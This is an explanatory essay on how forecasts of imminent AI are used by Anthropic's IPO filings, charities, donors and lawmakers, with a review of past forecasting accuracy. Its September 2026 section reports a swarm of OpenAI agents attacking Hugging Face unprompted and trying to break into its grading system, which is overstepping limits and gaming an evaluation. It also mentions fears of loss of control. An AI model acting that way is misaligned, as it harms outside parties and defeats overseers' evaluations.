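| Dangerous AI agents | Amodei, September 2026: within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", with no date |
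| Highly capable AI | Anthropic's earlier prediction: powerful AI by early 2027 | "widely available within a few years" |
| AI speeding up AI research | Favaro and Clark: a trend towards recursive self-improvement | Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration |

The statements are compatible, because a system can exist in early 2027 and become widely available years later. But someone who relied on the filing would have a much looser timeline than someone who relied on the speeches.

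Liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since they can be sued over a risk they left out. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Anthropic's filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence considered worst-case language typical of young technology companies and said it helps them deal with potential liabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). So a danger's presence on such a list is weak evidence that the company thinks it likely.

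David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, compared Anthropic with other companies and disagreed that this was ordinary. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, he said Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The blogger thezvi had the opposite complaint, that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger compared with what it says elsewhere.

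The SEC does not vouch for the claims in a company's registration statement. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. SEC staff can still ask a company to support its claims or explain its obligations. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November.

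### Spending commitments and accelerating research

The completed table showed $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some commitments run to 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that pace, it would bring in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in that year.

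The company had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets, enough for about two years of those payments. But the commitments create longer-term pressure, because Anthropic has to keep selling much more AI whether or not AGI arrives on time. This is a financial version of van Lente's cycle, in which a promise becomes something the company must deliver.

Long data centre contracts are not good evidence that a company privately expects slow progress, even if it says it expects AI to transform the world within a few years. The owners of data centres want long contracts, and a company that built powerful AI would still need computers to run it.

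The most direct claim of imminence in the filings was about research. In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The announcement came eight days after the amendment, and Anthropic had itself set the threshold and made the estimate.

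METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, had checked part of the claim by spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and that Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed estimates. METR's estimate is still much better evidence than a pitch to investors, because METR does not take payment for this work and would not profit from the sale of shares.

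Professional investors seem to have argued mostly about ordinary matters. Some pressed Anthropic to accept a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of the $2 trillion under discussion. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, their reasons included unsettled markets, opposition to data centres and doubt about how soon big technology companies would profit from AI.

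Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that trading opened at $111.50, about 34% higher, which put the company's value near $2 trillion. Amodei promised that day to take "as long as is necessary" to make the company's systems safe, which told new shareholders that the company might choose to delay them.

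### Appeals from AI safety charities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In December 2025 it held its first public fundraiser in six years. Its target was $6 million, and Anthropic's share sale raised more than 13,000 times that amount.

MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they decline to predict when someone will build it. Their case for urgency depends on how long governments need to prevent it. MIRI researchers wrote the proposed treaty on AI chips, which would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. That gives donors a specific reason, which computer scientists can dispute, to think a campaign will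 be harder in 2030 than today.

The fundraiser also had a nearer deadline. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, had agreed to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised by the end of December. American donors already tend to give then, because it is their last chance to claim a tax deduction for that year. Such deadlines encourage giving, but they have nothing to do with AI. A donor moved by the matching offer may want to ask whether the matching money would have gone to a similar cause anyway.

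A very short timeline can weaken a charity's appeal. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in three months, a new researcher would hardly have time to start work, and no legislature would pass a law in time. Charities need donors to believe that the danger is close and that there is still time to prevent it. This tempts charities to choose whichever date makes the best story, but it doesn't show that any charity has done so. A later section discusses whether the people who issue such warnings are sincere.

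### Giving now or giving later

Donors who accept that AI is dangerous still have to decide when to give. Supporters of patient giving think a donor should often invest the money and give a larger sum later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790, with instructions to lend it out and let it grow for two hundred years. By 1990 Boston's fund held close to $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors can do especially large amounts of good because most other donors are impatient and already pay for urgent needs.

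Franklin could assume that both cities would still exist, but someone who thinks AI may end or transform civilisation by 2029 has reason to doubt that a later gift will be of any use.

Suppose that in early 2026 a donor could either give $100,000 to AI safety at once or invest it at 7% a year until January 2029, when it would have grown to about $122,500. Suppose also that the later gift would be worthless if powerful AI arrived first, while the earlier gift would do its full good. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reproduced it, gives a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029. The later gift is then worth 72% of $122,500, or about $88,200, so giving now is better. If the chance were 10%, the later gift would be worth about $110,300 and waiting would be better. The two options are equal at about 18%.

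Other considerations can reverse either result:

| Chance that AI arrives first | What $1 buys in 2029, compared with 2026 | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | The same | $88,200 | Give now |
| 10% | The same | $110,300 | Wait |
| 28% | 30% more, because the donor knows which projects work | $114,700 | Wait |
| 10% | 30% less, because other donors have funded the best projects | $77,200 | Give now |

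The third row is the best argument for waiting to give. AI safety is a young field, and researchers may discover that methods they favour today are useless on more powerful systems. A donor who waits can avoid paying for those methods. But some learning happens only because somebody paid for the early work. Charities also need time to train people, who then train others, so the value of early gifts can grow, just as investments can.

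The fourth row has become more realistic since Anthropic went public. Its third-quarter accounts included $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and the company has created a class of voting shares that depends largely on how much stock employees pledge to charity. Many of these gifts will go to causes other than AI safety, but if even a small part goes to the field, it may soon have much more money than in 2025, and the best small projects will get funding more easily without the patient donor.

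A patient donor could invest in AI companies, hoping the shares will rise fastest if powerful AI comes early, and give the money away at the first clear sign of it rather than on a fixed date. Some donors call this mission hedging. It fails if the signs come too late for a charity to hire anyone, or if the market crashes just as the money is needed. Donors may also dislike investing in companies whose work they want to slow, although buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly.

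The example assumes that an early gift is always in time, but if AI arrived within a few months, both gifts would be wasted. That possibility reduces the value of giving now but not the value of waiting, because the calculation already counts a later gift as worthless in that case. With a 5% chance of such an early arrival, giving now would be worth $95,000, still more than the $88,200 in the first row.

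### If the date passes

Investors and donors take different risks when they act on the same forecast.

| | Company | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| What the giver hopes for | Profit | Less danger for everyone |
| Who gains if the forecast is wrong | Investors may still profit from ordinary products | The charity keeps the money, and the donor gets nothing back |
| What outsiders can check | Revenue, spending and test results | Research, staff and laws passed, but rarely the risk averted |
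| What happens if the date passes | The company can replace the old promise with sales or a new date | The charity must explain whether the danger was late, prevented or never there |

Investors who lose faith in a company's timeline can usually sell their shares, though not always at a good price, while donors cannot take back a gift and have no market price to show whether it helped. A missed date is also easier for a company to survive than for a charity, because customers will keep paying for a useful product that falls short of AGI. Although newcomers are only months behind, people who invested in 2023 have little reason to complain.

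A charity in the same position has less to offer. If it warned of disaster by 2028 and nothing happened, it could say that its work had helped prevent the disaster, but so could every other organisation in the field. MIRI avoids this problem by giving no date, but that means no single year can prove its forecast wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves made the same complaint about promises of AGI.

Donors can ask for commitments that fall due earlier. A charity that trains researchers can say how many it will train and where they should be working in two years. One that campaigns for a law can name the law and say what it will do if legislators reject it. Donors can also look at how a charity manages its savings. A charity that says powerful AI is probably coming by 2030, but keeps a reserve meant to last until 2045, should be able to explain why it isn't spending the money now.

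## How are short timelines used to argue for and against regulation?

A legislature can compel everyone, so a forecast that persuades lawmakers has wider effects than one that persuades investors or donors. But people who accept the forecast that powerful AI is near have asked lawmakers for opposite policies.

The Indian Express's *The AI safety debate* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who in September 2026 wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on more powerful models. Others want the government to license developers, while President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Some think it is too early to legislate. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that the technology was still changing quickly and that a law aimed at the largest models might miss smaller ones that proved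 just as dangerous.

Each conclusion depends on a further premise.

| Conclusion | What it assumes besides a near date | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development | Nobody can yet control such systems, and rivals will stop too | Krueger |
| License or inspect developers | Officials or independent testers can recognise a dangerous model | Altman in 2023, Amodei in 2026 |
| Race a rival | Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage | Trump |
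| Hold off on legislation | A law written for today's models won't fit tomorrow's | Newsom, about the 2024 bill |

Shorter timelines can strengthen all four arguments, including the last, since faster progress would make a law obsolete sooner. Evidence about timing therefore can't settle which argument is right.

### Threats to survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an ordinary political issue becomes a matter of security. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that a threat will destroy something people value, such as a state or a way of life, unless it is stopped at once. The speaker then claims the right to break normal rules, for example by acting in secret, bypassing parliament or suspending rights. The speaker has securitised the issue only if the audience accepts this. Otherwise, the attempt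 is just a "securitising move".

In securitisation theory, a government can securitise an imaginary danger or fail to securitise a real one. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde usually regarded securitisation as a failure of normal politics and preferred to return issues to open debate, although they accepted that it is sometimes unavoidable.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) raise a similar worry about AI in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They studied 31 texts, most from the year after ChatGPT's release, and found calls for immediate action among AI enthusiasts, people who feared catastrophe, and critics of both. They argue that such calls leave too little time for democratic decisions and give power to whoever seems best able to respond, often the AI companies.

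The study examines prominent texts, so it describes the most visible part of the debate. Its argument also fits some demands better than others. People who call for a pause are asking for more time to decide, which democratic debate needs. But someone would have to judge when it was safe to end the pause, and that person could gain a great deal of power.

### Acting before the evidence

Lawmakers often have to decide whether to act before anyone can show them how serious a danger is. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may pass rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready, and it may then be too late to reduce it.

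If legislators wait for proof that AI can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the clearest proof would be an attack. But if they act on a guess, they may make every developer pay for tests that measure the wrong thing, and a model that passes may seem safer than it is.

The report describes some ways to soften the dilemma. Governments and companies can set up early warning systems and agree in advance on precautions to take if certain evidence appears. They can also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both depend on someone outside the company being able to see the evidence.

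Evidence that AI could cause human extinction is especially thin. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a point of no return. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their review excludes later findings about AI agents that misbehaved outside the laboratory. They conclude that regulators should concentrate on how companies build and use AI today, because any dangerous future would have to develop from those conditions.

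### The statements of 2023

In the pause letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, and its co-signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause.

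No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence. Two weeks later he joined Amodei, Hassabis, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

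The statement gave no date and proposed no policy, which made it easier for people with conflicting plans to sign. In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms, it identified a threat and what was threatened, but claimed no exceptional powers. The pause letter came closer to a full securitising move because its signatories wanted governments to halt an industry. Its audience refused the demand.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. She used the warning to introduce plans for both more oversight and more AI. She proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, and offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models.

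Bareis and colleagues are partly right to treat the speech as a sign that talk of catastrophe was already shaping policy. The statement did not start the Commission's main AI law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and lawmakers negotiated for three years. The Act also bans some present-day practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, so fear of extinction had not displaced concern about existing harms. The warnings had a clearer influence on the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of its working groups, and signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to assess the risk of losing control of them.

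American results were less durable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The bill that Newsom vetoed, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes. Bareis and colleagues say that the Center for AI Safety helped draft it, and they criticise its concern with models "not yet known to exist". But a law that covered only known models would always come after the danger. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

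### The race with China

By 2025 the American government was using the importance of AI as a reason to avoid regulation. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Altman had told senators in May that requiring companies to get approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

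Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same rivalry. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, it said it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for stricter chip export controls and more government testing of models.

The race argument did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

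Whether a country should slow down for safety depends on two dangers. Slowing down is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of losing control × loss from losing control > rise in the chance that a rival leads × loss from the rival's lead

Suppose losing control of AI would be ten times as bad for Americans as a Chinese lead, and slowing down for a year would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than 2 percentage points.

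China's response affects both the safety gained from an American slowdown and the chance of a Chinese lead. If China slows down too, the chance of a Chinese lead hardly changes, so even a small gain in safety justifies the slowdown. If China carries on, American restraint may gain little, because a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its AI instead. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made this objection in 2026, saying that a US halt would be "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks", according to TheWrap. This is an overstatement, since the world would be safer if fewer companies took the risk, but the benefit would be smaller than if China slowed down too.

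People also disagree about what it means to win the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes winning as either reaching superintelligence first or making the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. He thinks China already leads in the second, because people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. That race does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. A politician who switches between the two can make an ordinary contest for customers sound like a struggle for survival.

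Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Anyone who expects the first superintelligence to escape its makers' control has little reason to want to build it first.

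### GPT-5 and the claim that the warnings had failed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after Altman had promised a great deal, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

The journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who worked on AI safety for an article in MIT Technology Review that December. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, in his newsletter Obsolete, contains the article's opening. Most of them had moved their timelines slightly later but had not changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people should be working on the problem even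 if AGI was possible only within the next 30 years.

Russell's reply defends the claim that AI is dangerous, but not every argument for acting quickly. Someone who had called for an emergency law because AGI was two years away would have needed a new argument if it was actually twenty years away.

The advisers' inference was weak in any case. Few forecasters had predicted AGI by August 2025, so one disappointing product could not prove most of them wrong. According to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model, while a more capable experimental one had won a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who are sceptical of rapid change, objected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone GPT-5 had won over to their view might not have understood it.

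By November 2026, when Mother Jones described the best models as superhuman at mathematics, the advisers' judgment looked premature. The White House's position had also been awkward from the start. If AGI was far off, the government had less reason to rush safety laws, but it also had less reason to worry that they would slow the race to build AGI. The advisers could have avoided this problem by saying that the race was for chips and customers rather than AGI.

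### September 2026

In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, he said, but kept building it because they thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is the argument from the race with China, applied to companies. His announcement spread so widely that two days later Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why so many earlier warnings had not.

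Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought present models posed little risk but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. The two posts made different forecasts, though a reader could easily have taken them for one. Coxon had named the end of the decade without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave a probability over a period about six years longer.

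On 12 September Amodei published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about that summer, AI had been helping to build better AI and had made progress much faster. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, and had tried to break into the system that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

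1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

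Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Altman said OpenAI would match it, and he and Musk supported the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown because he thought companies already had good reasons to make their systems safe.

Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two would now be well spent. He assumes that better AI makes safety research more productive, so a later pause can be more useful than an early one. He may be right about research, but governments could have used the time in other ways. Evaluators need training and legislatures need years to write rules, and both can start before a dangerous model exists.

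Within hours, Sanders replied that the proposal was a start but not enough, because someone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes". On 14 September Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in the Guardian that the companies "cannot slow down alone" and that governments had to make a safety agreement, according to Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself*.

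Trump rejected all of this the same day. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart (High IQ!) President", according to The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026). He said that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. In another post that afternoon, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

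Trump dismissed one threat to survival while announcing another. He warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). This fits Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory better than the extinction warnings do, because he presented critics as enemies and asked people to trust a president instead of new laws. He also claimed the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. In June his administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds. Sanders and Casar had also proposed drastic measures, but they submitted them to Congress, where opponents could debate and defeat them.

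China's reaction gave little encouragement to people who wanted a joint slowdown. Amodei had also asked for stricter controls on chip exports, and the state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. It is hard to persuade a rival to slow down with you while you try to cut off its chip supply, although Amodei could reply that a chip shortage gives the rival more reason to negotiate.

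Observers disagree about what China's leaders fear. Hinton told Lovely that because many of them were engineers, they understood AI's dangers better than Western politicians did. GZERO Media argued that they worried mainly about spies and the Communist Party's hold on power. Either fear could be a reason to regulate AI at home, but the Party might protect its power without slowing development.

### November 2026

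On 5 November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence because it might help competitors speed up their own research. This made the evidence dilemma worse, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide data that could have shown legislators whether to hurry, and publishing that data might have sped up the race.

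One of METR's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR has since begun requiring researchers in that position to withdraw. METR also needs the company's permission to look inside. It lacks the legal guarantees of independence and access that bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a model, have.

Later that month OpenAI published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure. Both findings can be true, since the companies may use AI differently. A legislator who saw only METR's headline would have had a stronger reason to act quickly than one who saw only OpenAI's. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is very worried about an intelligence explosion, as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

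Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Soon afterwards Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did "over the next year" would greatly affect the future. He feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that people could lose control. According to Common Dreams, Wang was reacting to an announcement by an Anthropic mathematician, who said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

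The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down, or that the government should force it to. An appeal with a deadline but no proposed action is hard to support or oppose. By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027.

Congress would struggle to meet a one-year deadline. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and he had already rejected new rules. Progress in mathematics also doesn't show how many months remain. Recursive self-improvement could leave little time to act, but METR and OpenAI disagreed about the evidence for its speed.

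| Who | What they asked for | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause until safety rules exist | Congress had not passed the bill |
| Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman | A built-in way to shut down every developer's models, under his AI Kill Switch Act | Congress had not passed the bill |
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators, then limits on the pace of development | Anthropic had promised access to six METR staff, but no federal law required it |
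| Krueger and Turner | An international moratorium (Krueger) or safety agreement (Turner) | Neither existed |
| Trump | No new restrictions | Congress had passed no law to slow or license advanced AI |
| Hinton | Action by Congress within about a year | Congress had not acted |
| Wang | "Meaningfully different actions" by the whole industry | He had not named any |

Most binding American rules on AI came from states. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, while Congress and the White House were still negotiating over independent audits.

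### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think people who warn about AI have made the danger worse. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who wanted to slow AI down only accelerated it. The AI Now Institute contends in *The AGI Mythology* that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to help the industry.

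In March 2026 the psychologist Gary Marcus linked warnings of imminent AGI to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use the company's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then made a contract with OpenAI. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because campaigners had spent years telling Washington that the technology would soon change the world. He thinks their warnings also made AI companies rich and gave them free publicity.

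Marcus was building on an essay by Casey Mock. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reproduces the essay's opening. Mock asks readers to imagine a six-year-old who sees a McDonald's Happy Meal advertisement in every commercial break. By analogy, he thinks campaigners who described AI as the most powerful weapon in history should not have been surprised when the Pentagon wanted it.

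The best evidence for the general claim is from February 2023, when Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, the most prominent person warning about superintelligence, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know what led to OpenAI's founding.

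The effect of recent warnings is less clear. ChatGPT had 100 million users before the first open letter of 2023, so investors who wanted a share of a fast-growing business had reason to invest without warnings of catastrophe. Hegseth could want a useful model for ordinary military reasons, and Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" responsible. In the 1980s, DARPA's managers raised alarm in Congress about Japan without help from people who feared superintelligence.

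Trump's behaviour also fits the theory poorly, since he calls the warnings a hoax and races to develop AI anyway. Marcus could answer that governments hear that AI is powerful and ignore the part about danger. That is plausible, but governments could just as well hear that AI is powerful from companies' sales pitches, and companies advertise far more than campaigners do.

In a LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter defended trying to gain time. He wrote that most campaigners want the time for alignment research, and that technical progress tends to accumulate, so an extra year could help even if governments did nothing useful with it. But he had become pessimistic about solving the technical problems even in a hundred years, which would make the extra time worth much less.

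Warnings probably also did some good by giving legislators more reason to write SB 53 and the European code of practice. A fair judgment of campaigners would weigh the benefits of these rules against any extra investment and rivalry that the warnings caused, but nobody has measured either.

Marcus worries that people will ignore a warning about real AGI after too many false ones. Part of his case against the warnings now looks weaker. In 2025 he wrote that he could see no sign of AI competing with human scientists except in menial work such as completing code. According to Mother Jones, by November 2026 the best models were superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. He also thinks 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare, so he shares much of the campaigners' urgency, though he doesn't accept their dates.

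### Reform without a crisis date

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want governments to prepare for advanced AI without betting on a sudden transformation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They think many AI executives underestimate this limit, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics when they treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe.

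Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues instead ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them more dangerous. They recommend similar reforms in other institutions. They also want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, because they do not expect anyone to keep highly capable models out of the wrong hands.

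Kapoor and colleagues still take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, AI agents could not carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result is a useful check on benchmarks whose tasks have easily verified answers, but it applies to the models of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat the test.

Their approach has an advantage in the evidence dilemma, because better trials and stronger defences would be useful on any timeline. GZERO Media also argues for regulation without talk of the apocalypse. It proposes an independent international body, like a central bank, to manage systemic risks, and hopes that a smaller crisis will persuade governments to create it. Relying on a crisis to get a law is risky, because legislators have little time to think after a disaster.

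Organisational obstacles do not slow every danger, though. A criminal can use a new model to break into a hospital's computers long before the hospital starts using the model itself. Institutional reform can reduce that danger only if defenders act before attackers do, so a government would have to decide which reforms are most urgent even if no one had predicted a date for a crisis. Repairing the software that runs hospitals and power grids is more urgent than redesigning clinical trials.

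## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Anyone who cites a date to argue for funding or a new law is relying on a forecast. Researchers have checked AI forecasts in two ways. Some have collected old predictions and looked for patterns. Others have asked people for probabilities on questions whose answers would soon be known, then scored the responses.

### Predictions before 2012

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. The most common forecast was that such AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, consistent with the popular belief that it is always that far away. The data did not support another popular belief, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

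Forecasts that keep placing AI about the same number of years away are a bad sign. If forecasters were learning about an event with a more or less fixed date, the predicted wait should shrink as the event came closer. I. J. Good's predicted wait instead grew from 16 years to about 24. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, in 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994.

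Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The claim came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read one of them, "expert authority", as a list of experts. That column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in their paper.

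That column seems to have marked predictions that rested on an expert's opinion alone. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on an expert's judgement counted as an expert. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions according to who had made them.

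| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers are the most optimistic group, but this does not show that they know more. People who expect AGI soon have the best reason to work on it, so the researchers' optimism may have come before their expertise. Armstrong also called the data "incredibly sparse", and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

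A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right.

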